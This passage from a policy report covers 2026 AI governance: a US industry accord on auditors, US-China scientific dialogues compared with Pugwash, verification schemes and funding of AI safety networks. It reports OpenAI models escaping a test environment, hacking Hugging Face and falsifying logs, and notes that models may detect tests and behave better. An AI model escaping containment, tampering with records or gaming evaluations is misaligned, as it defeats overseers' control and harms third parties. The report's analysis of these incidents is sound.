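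The promise of external auditors owes more to experts. Safety researchers had argued for years that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, California's working group had said much the same, and Illinois had already made audits compulsory. But the companies' interests shaped the form these audits will take. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. With the Frontier Act before Congress, the companies and Trump may also have seen a voluntary promise to hire auditors as a way to avoid government auditors.

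Public alarm probably explains the timing. Trump had known about Mythos since at least June and about the Hugging Face break-in since July, yet he was still dismissing the danger in mid-September. After Coxon's post, reporters asked him about extinction and members of both parties demanded a law. But no minutes or memoirs yet show why he changed course, and he may not have changed his mind about the danger. The accord required little of him and let him keep opposing regulation.

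It also contains nothing about pacing, the one thing more than a thousand of the companies' own employees had asked for. The experts got the checks that were compatible with a policy of rapid development.

On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has an auditor, but judging the quality of the audits will take longer because the companies choose the auditors and have not yet agreed on what the auditors should test.

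## Can Chinese and Western scientists influence AI policy together?

President Trump's main objection to slowing down AI was that China would win the race, and only American companies signed the White House accord. Since 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists has been trying to agree on what China and the United States should do. Supporters compare the group's meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to the Pugwash conferences.

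Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the fullest comparison with Pugwash. He credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the ABM Treaty, and hopes that scientists with inside knowledge of AI can have a similar effect. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third dialogue. He is more confident about Pugwash's influence than the Soviet records support.

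### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first dialogue, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton joined later and signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series.

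| Meeting | Date | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinate safety research and governance across countries |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Agree on red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice | Later in 2024 | Prepare for emergencies, make developers demonstrate safety, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Test models before release, set red lines, and study systems that are safe by design |
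| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Stop AI from spreading the ability to carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The Beijing red lines would forbid systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice, the scientists proposed a way to enforce them. Each government would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", an argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely, and the government could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. An international body would help national authorities coordinate their rules.

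The London statement was narrower. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), an announcement from the institute Zhang founded, gives the full text. The statement warns that within a year, people with few resources and no government behind them will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set those levels in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises. On biology, they want all countries to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that suppliers don't unknowingly help someone make a dangerous virus. Loss of control over AI, which dominated the earlier statements, is mentioned only as a further risk.

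The change made political sense because both governments fear terrorists and criminals, and each can act against them without trusting the other. But as in the nuclear cases, it is harder to show that the scientists made a difference when the change suited both governments.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists can often agree on what to study before they agree on what governments should do. In April 2025, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore to choose research priorities, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers how to assess an AI system's risks, build one that people can trust, and monitor it and intervene once it is running.

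Rivals have less reason to keep this kind of research secret, since the United States gains little if a Chinese model disobeys its operators. But a method for making models more reliable can also make them more useful, commercially and militarily. Agreement on research topics also doesn't meet Haas's definition, which requires shared causal beliefs, because two scientists can both want to study a danger while disagreeing about how large it is. Bengio, Russell and Zhang sat on the eight-member planning committee, so the Singapore document does not independently confirm what IDAIS has said.

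### Talks before the September summit

In September 2026, shortly before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held unofficial talks with American counterparts. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues spoke to several participants for the Financial Times. The talks included a Tsinghua institute that studies AI governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Some employees of leading AI companies also took part, although the companies had held no formal talks with each other about risk.

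Participants said both sides worried about very powerful AI systems escaping control. They saw room for agreement on joint safety tests, ways to disclose malicious use, and an official channel for early warnings when an advanced system behaved unexpectedly or caused harm. One participant took a proposal along these lines to the Trump administration. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the proposal had shown no sign of gaining support.

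### What the governments agreed

Chinese and U.S. officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, Sun writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

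Disagreements about its scope and timing then delayed it for months. Choi's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* summarises a South China Morning Post report that officials eventually made the first session part of trade talks in New York. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and vice-premier He Lifeng led those talks on 20 September.

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, the governments announced two decisions on AI. They would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

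The US-China AI channel was at first an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff, according to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

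Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said some minimal safeguards would be positive but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

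If Bessent's account is complete, the agreement on military AI extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations. It is very hard to check, because a foreign government cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

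Officials also planned a separate working round. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the round took place.

### Did the scientists influence these decisions?

The participant's proposal to the Trump administration is the closest thing to a documented link. Yang describes the incident channel as an American idea, and it resembles the early-warning line that participants in the unofficial talks had in mind. An official may have adopted the proposal in the final days before the summit. But the only report on how the administration received it is discouraging, and hotlines between rivals have been a familiar idea since the Cuban missile crisis.

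After the summit, Bessent said that future talks could cover runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects are also close to the list in the London statement, but by September officials could have compiled them from the news. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

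In another incident, in the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East and got a false report that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, two days before the talks in New York. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology site, treats the incident as the direct cause of the channel.

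Neither government has made that connection, and the timing supports only part of it. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, four months before the public heard about the ship. The story could have added urgency to the incident channel, which was new in September. A run of real accidents probably did more than any statement by scientists to persuade the two governments that they needed a way to call each other.

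The November result is some evidence against the scientists' influence, since its most specific point was about military decisions by states, a subject the London statement did not discuss.

The scientists' influence on Xi's own language is harder to judge. In July 2026 he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a danger the Venice statement had named two years earlier. But MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such remarks compiled by an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI, traces Chinese interest in global rules back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. The scientists may have helped turn this general interest into specific concerns, but those concerns may also have come from Xi's own advisers.

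The dialogues may still have had an effect. Evangelista found some of his best evidence about Pugwash in Moscow archives decades after the meetings, and nobody outside the two governments can yet read the papers behind the September agreement. For now, the claim that IDAIS influenced the agreement rests on similar ideas and suggestive timing.

### What each side objects to

On 12 September, less than two weeks before the summit, Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI. He wanted any slowdown to come with measures to preserve the American lead, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and action against "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute that took part in the unofficial talks, told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts were deeply worried and disappointed. They wanted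 to work with Americans on advanced risks, she said, but Amodei's essay suggested there was less room for this than they had thought.

An example shows why it was hard to win support for the essay in Beijing. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and pause for three. If Chinese developers carry on, the lead shrinks to three months, which Washington would resist. If chip restrictions delay the Chinese developers by three months as well, the lead stays at six, and China has shared in the slowdown without catching up.

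A Chinese leader could still accept Amodei's proposal if he thought that an out-of-control American AI system would harm China too. American physicists who argued against missile defence at Pugwash could explain what the Soviet Union would gain. Amodei, by contrast, was writing for Americans who feared losing the lead, and the terms that might reassure them made his proposal less attractive to China.

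Other Chinese objections concern what the United States has already done. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the commerce ministry complained in December that Washington had restricted access to advanced chips and to computing power rented overseas, and had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets "without any factual basis". But some Chinese reluctance has little to do with Washington. A person familiar with the regulators' thinking told Olcott and colleagues that strict controls would not serve China's interests while it was still catching up, and an investor in two Chinese AI companies said safety rarely came up at investors' meetings.

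American officials say the competition leaves little room for agreement. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Chinese officials reject the accusation and say it ignores the companies' own innovations. China has also defended distillation as normal industry practice.

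These disputes make even safety cooperation awkward. To test a model thoroughly, outsiders need to ask it many questions and study its answers, but a company can use those answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. An American developer that suspects Chinese laboratories of doing this will hesitate to give Chinese testers extensive access. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

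### How the dialogues differ from Pugwash

Two Soviet participants in Pugwash had senior colleagues whom the Soviet leaders respected, and Evgeny Velikhov later advised Gorbachev directly. The dialogues have no publicly known figure with comparable ties. The closest is Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter about AI safety in China, reports that he spoke at the Shanghai AI conference that July and warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. The fourth dialogue took place on the sidelines of that conference. Zheng was not one of the dialogues' four conveners, but his briefing shows that scientists with such views can reach China's top leaders.

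In the United States, company executives have better access to political leaders than scientists do. Amodei and Sam Altman have both met Trump, and the German Marshall Fund expected Altman and Elon Musk to attend the state dinner for Xi. Bengio advises many governments, but the US government refused to endorse his report.

It is difficult for outsiders to judge how independent participants are of the state. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can make these discussions less political, but warns that officials may co-opt supposedly independent experts or blame them. Tsinghua is a state university, and the Chinese government launched its own plan for governing AI at the Shanghai conference. However, the signatories of the London statement asked for more testing and possible delays before the release of "open-weight"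 models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterward. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models this way, so Chinese signatories who only repeated their country's commercial position would have had good reason to leave that request out.

Some supervision by Beijing might even help, as state supervision did with Pugwash, if officials read reports of what American scientists say. Western participants have their own entanglements, as several advise governments or have worked for AI companies.

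The largest difference from 1957 is the number of other channels. American and Soviet scientists then had almost no other way to discuss security. Chinese and American specialists now meet at UN forums, at industry conferences and in other Track II dialogues. Carnegie's Scott Singer has convened some of these dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bessent can also call He Lifeng directly. A single meeting is therefore less likely to give officials an idea they would not have heard elsewhere.

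Unlike the official channel, the dialogues have continued through a change of American president and bring together people who understand how the models work. Choi reports that the governments were considering a permanent body that would include research institutes and companies. If they create one, scientists who already know each other could staff much of it.

### What could both countries measure?

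The seismic stations in Kazakhstan were convincing partly because an explosion sends waves through rock even if the government responsible wants to hide it. An AI model in a data centre gives off no such signal, so scientists who want the two countries to make an agreement need something else that both can check.

Shared tests are the most developed option. American and Chinese specialists are able to run such tests, and could give their models the same tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare the results. Under the London statement, each leading AI country should build its own testing capacity. Ahead of the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging methods would not show that either side had reported its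 results honestly. A developer could also train a model on the test questions, or the model could detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual.

Scientists could begin with open-weight models. Teams in both countries could download the same model, test it separately and compare their scores, much as the seismologists in Kazakhstan checked their equipment with chemical explosions of known size. They would learn whether each other's tests were reliable without any company revealing secrets, but they would learn nothing about the unreleased models that worry people most.

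Incident reporting is less advanced, although the September agreement created a channel for the reports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. California requires such reports and New York will from January, but these are state laws. According to Huxiu, the two governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

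Governments can check some of each other's reports of AI incidents against evidence at home. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators can compare the hospital's records with what Washington reports. Such records are the closest AI equivalent to the seismic waves that let one country detect another's nuclear tests. They are less dependable, though, because agents may tamper with them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An accident that stays inside a laboratory leaves no evidence abroad, so the other government has to trust the report.

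Monitoring computing hardware would address that problem most directly, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. If a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, those chips can do at most 300,000 chip-days of work in 30 days. If tamper-proof records account for 280,000 of these, 20,000 remain unexplained. An inspector could then rule out a secret training run there that needed 200,000 chip-days, without learning what the declared work was for.

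The calculation fails if the country has undeclared chips or rents chips abroad, or if better methods reduce the number needed for a dangerous model. Both countries would also have to trust the device that keeps the records. China is trying to build its own chips, so a system that worked only on American ones would cover less and less of its computing. Chinese officials would also have reason to fear that an American monitoring device was a tool for spying.

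In Venice in 2024, the scientists said that hardware monitoring, together with independent audits and software records, might "eventually" make full verification possible. They asked for international teams to develop the methods and try to defeat them, with funding that would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The agreements announced in September and November 2026 do not provide for such monitoring.

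## Who pays for expert networks?

In 1963 the American branch of Pugwash thought it needed $50,000 a year, and in most years it raised about half of that. AI safety experts have far more money, but a handful of donors supply much of it. People have suspected both groups of saying what their funders want to hear.

### Cyrus Eaton's terms

A few days after Bertrand Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in 1955, Cyrus Eaton, who owned steel companies and a railway, offered to pay for the conference it called for if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer if they met in Monte Carlo. Russell's group wanted donors who set no conditions, and took Eaton's money only after its plan to meet in India fell through.

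*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes how much the scientists came to rely on Eaton. He alone paid for the first two conferences. Austrian public funds made the third possible in 1958, but the Americans had to raise money for their own travel. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton.

Eaton also supplied an office. His assistant, Betty Royon, and a British radiobiologist, Patricia Lindop, processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes at the second conference. Later in 1958 Royon's staff sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers held the fourth conference, near Vienna in July 1959, without Eaton's money or staff. Joseph Rotblat judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because nobody had organised it properly. Pugwash met at Eaton's lodge again the next month.

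In return, Eaton wanted to be heard, and he insisted on giving a public speech at the end of the Austrian conference. He sent the proceedings of the second conference to Nikita Khrushchev, and when the Soviet leader replied, Eaton issued a statement discussing the meeting, although the organising committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. Khrushchev found him useful because an American capitalist's support made it harder to dismiss Pugwash as a communist front. In the United States, their friendship made it easier to do so, especially after Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

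That September, newspapers quoted Eaton as saying that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The committee's three American members answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which one of them edited. They wrote that Soviet colleagues had offered to host because every earlier conference had been in the West. They added that Eaton had never decided what the scientists discussed and that in future he could attend only as a guest.

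The three had an obvious reason to play down his role. But Sachse's evidence supports them on the main point, since it shows that Eaton shaped the conferences' publicity, management and name rather than their conclusions. His money damaged Pugwash's reputation, but there is no sign that it bought the scientists' opinions. The Americans also wanted to drop the name "Pugwash" because they thought it put off other donors, but they failed to persuade the rest of the committee.

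### Pugwash after Eaton

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes the American group's accounts from the historian Paul Rubinson's study.

| Date | Finances of US Pugwash |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Leaders estimate that they need $50,000 |
| End of 1964 | Income of $21,000 for the year, all but $500 of it spent |
| October 1965 | $27,794 received so far and $15,376 spent, with $26,450 of bills to come |
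| March 1966 | $45,000 in hand |

In October 1965 Pugwash was about $9,000 short, even with another $5,000 expected from a small foundation. The Ford Foundation rescued it, at one point giving about $20,000 a year, nearly as much as the group's total income in 1964. Ford became another donor that Pugwash could hardly do without. It was more respectable in Washington than Eaton, but also closer to the government. From 1966 its president was McGeorge Bundy, who had just stepped down as President Johnson's national security adviser.

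Lack of money made the Pugwash conferences less international than their founders had intended. National groups paid for their own scientists' travel, and the central committee could only sometimes help those with no other funds, so fewer people came from distant countries. For years Pugwash also could not afford a central office.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered Pugwash an impressive possible case of philanthropic impact, because $50,000 in 1963 was worth only about $410,000 in 2019. The impact is uncertain, since it depends on how much the conferences contributed to the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Karnofsky also doubted that donors would find many similar opportunities today, because he thought a series of meetings between top scientists would now have little trouble raising such a sum.

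### American foundations and the Soviet state

By the 1980s, American foundations regularly funded work on nuclear weapons issues. The Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million on anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*. The MacArthur Foundation funded the US National Academy of Sciences' work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. Investment earnings eventually raised the total to more than $5 million, according to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

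The seismic stations in Kazakhstan cost much more than a conference. NRDC estimated its own first-year costs at $2.4 million, more than ten times what US Pugwash had wanted in 1963, even after adjusting for inflation. Cochran reports that equipment for the second phase alone, including custom-built seismometers, cost more than $600,000.

In *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), the seismologists thank one anonymous donor and six foundations, including MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund. More than 100 individuals also gave money, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). With so many contributors, no donor could speak for the project as Eaton had seemed to speak for Pugwash. The American half received no government money, which made it easier for NRDC to disagree with the Reagan administration.

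Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that Evgeny Velikhov first hoped to pay for the monitoring with donations from people and organisations worried about nuclear war, and said the scientists would need nobody's permission. But he needed the Soviet government's approval, and the Soviet side paid part of the cost, built the underground vaults and brought in power lines.

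NRDC wanted a test ban before it raised any money, so a sceptic could reasonably expect it to find that a ban was verifiable. The best answer was that independent seismologists could check its work against other data.

The Nobel Peace Prize brought IPPNW $225,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Doctors' Group Gets Peace Prize* (1985). That was about $1.55 per member. In the year to June 2025, the federation had revenue of about $400,000 and spent about $80,000 more than that, according to a summary of its tax filing.

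Critics of IPPNW, the doctors' federation, worried more about the state behind its Soviet members than about its donors. *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a hostile American government report, lists IPPNW among groups that Moscow "attempts to manipulate but does not directly control". It contrasts these groups with the World Peace Council, a front organisation that depended heavily on the Soviet Peace Fund.

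The Soviet Peace Fund, headed by the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, supported 16 Soviet public organisations. Factories and farms held "work shifts for peace", after which employees gave up a day's wages. American officials called these donations disguised levies. Kerans reports in *The Soviet Peace Fund* (1987) that her hosts in the official peace movement told her people gave voluntarily, and she compared the pressure on them to an office charity collection. Her hosts said the fund took in 400 million roubles a year, but did not think they had to explain in detail how they spent it. Karpov said that the Communist Party guided the fund, so it was not independent, even if workers gave willingly.

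A Soviet group could refuse government money and still depend on the state, because the party controlled the main charity, the Soviet Peace Fund. In the late 1980s Velikhov helped set up the International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity, based in Moscow. According to a press report quoted in SourceWatch's *International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity*, the foundation would accept nothing from Soviet government agencies and hoped for grants from American philanthropies. But it did take a large contribution from the Soviet Peace Fund.

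### Where the money for AI safety comes from

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, received most of its wealth as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

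| Source of money | Amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $46 million for AI safety in 2023 | Research, policy groups, fellowships |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI | Non-profits |
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in 2021 | Campaigns, grants |
| British government | About £66 million a year for its AI Security Institute | Testing and research inside government |
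| US government | $10 million for its AI institute in 2024 | Testing and standards |

The figure for Coefficient Giving comes from Stephen McAleese's overview of the field's funding, and the organisation has expanded since. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in a single round. After adjusting for inflation, even the older figure is roughly a hundred times what US Pugwash wanted in 1963.

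Frontier developers spend most of their safety money on their own staff, but some goes to outsiders. In July 2025, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Companies also give outside testers free model access and computing credits. METR accepts both but has refused payment from developers for its evaluations.

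### From a grant to a government office

A research grant usually goes to a university or non-profit, which uses it for salaries and computing. Training programmes such as MATS give newcomers a stipend and an experienced supervisor for a few months. Many then find jobs at non-profits or AI companies. Because the field is small, a donor who pays for training can influence which questions a large share of its future members learn how to study.

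Policy fellowships bring experts closer to government decisions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began with Open Philanthropy's support, recruits people with technical knowledge, teaches them how government works and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. The fellowship covers their pay, so a member of Congress with a small budget gets a specialist at no cost, who may help draft questions for a hearing or explain a bill. Fellows answer to the office they work in, but they arrive with ideas about which risks matter.

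Donors can also pay for the institutions that officials consult. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models.

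This is the institutionalisation that Haas describes, with donors paying for some of the steps. The order is fairly good evidence that the money helped experts gain access. It is weaker evidence that the money changed what the government did, because the White House had its own reasons for wanting information about the models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Do the donors shape the advice?

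Brendan Bordelon set out the main criticism in Politico in October 2023. His article reported that a few billionaires were paying for a network of advisers in Washington who worried about AI catastrophes. Critics told him that the advisers were drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading companies from competition.

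Some of the donors had a stake in those companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million, in a partnership that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

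Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that Horizon chooses and places its fellows independently of its donors. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that he would not personally profit. Tallinn was paying for work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, so his investment cannot explain why he began to worry. It could still affect which solutions he prefers, since a part-owner of a careful company may favor rules that such companies can easily meet.

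The dispute over California's failed bill SB 1047 is limited evidence that donors' shares in Anthropic did not determine the advice they funded. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill and gave it only cautious approval even after they made changes.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Most of the six winners argued that some part of the case for alarm was weaker than many in the field believed. One put the chance that AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers by default at under 1 per cent. The prizes suggest that the funder could tolerate dissent, but contradicting it is riskier for people whose salaries it pays than for contest entrants.

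Donors can make a view seem more common among experts than it is, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers study AI, and half of them expect a catastrophe unless governments act. A donor who shares this fear gives grants to 40 of the worried researchers and 10 of the others. Of the funded researchers, 80 per cent share the donor's fear, compared with 50 per cent of all 100. An official who meets only the funded researchers will overestimate how much experts agree.

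Money from companies raises the same doubts. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced a high score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that the funding had altered the problems or the score, but people began to discuss the sponsor instead of the work, as they had with Eaton.

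### The industry's political money

Companies that oppose strict rules can spend much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The two sums total $190 million, about four times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

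Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. These totals are not directly comparable, because most philanthropic grants for AI safety pay for research and training, and American charities are not allowed to support candidates. A million dollars spent on a congressional race therefore creates political pressure much more directly than a million spent on research.

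Supporters of regulation have election money too, but much of it comes from within the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation helps supporters of regulation compete with Leading the Future. It also lets opponents describe safety rules as a way for one company to hurt its rivals, much as critics of Pugwash used Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev against the group.

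### Poor networks and rich ones

Pugwash depended first on Eaton and then on Ford because it was short of money, by $9,000 at one point, and could not easily refuse a donor. But hardly anyone could have joined it for the money. Most of its American members had posts and reputations elsewhere, so they could criticise a sponsor in print without losing their jobs.

Many AI safety experts depend on donors, whose money lets them work on the subject full time. Few physicists could do that with arms control in 1960. The same donors may also have paid for an expert's training, first job and current research, and may fund most of the places where that expert could work next. More grants from these donors would make the field larger but not more independent. Government institutes help because they answer to ministers rather than philanthropists, although ministers can cut their budgets or change their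 priorities.

Philanthropists cover METR's costs, so it can refuse developers' fees for testing their models. This protects its judgement from the companies it evaluates, as long as its donors do not object to its findings.

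## Which conditions for success hold for AI safety experts?

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, judged that AI researchers and campaigners met most of the conditions for success on Cross's list. Their subject was new and uncertain, companies and governments listened to them, and they had respected data on matters such as how often machine-learning systems make mistakes. They had also started early and were more united than the people who downplayed the problems.

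Belfield's best evidence came from Google, where 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, under which the company supplied AI to the US military. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed this partly to the bargaining power of AI researchers, who were scarce and hard to replace. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

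Military AI was also where observers most doubted that the experts were coherent enough. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew on nuclear history to argue that epistemic communities can bring about arms control if they are organised. Belfield reported scepticism that military AI experts could play the role American arms controllers played in the ABM Treaty. He conceded that they had not secured a ban on autonomous weapons, but thought their campaign had progressed about as far as the landmine campaign had at the same stage.

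Belfield expected AI to become less novel and more political, which would reduce the experts' opportunity for influence but not end it. AI has become more political, as he predicted. It has also stayed novel for longer than he expected because each generation of models has brought new problems, a possibility he allowed for. He left open whether the experts would stay united.

### The Hugging Face break-in

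Haas thought that leaders often need a crisis before they ask experts for help. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was nearly a natural test of this idea.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had told them to look for complex ways to attack a system and had deliberately left some safeguards off. The models found a flaw in their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

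The White House first responded by monitoring the incident, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. State governments did more. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama issued a subpoena that month, and California did so in September. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

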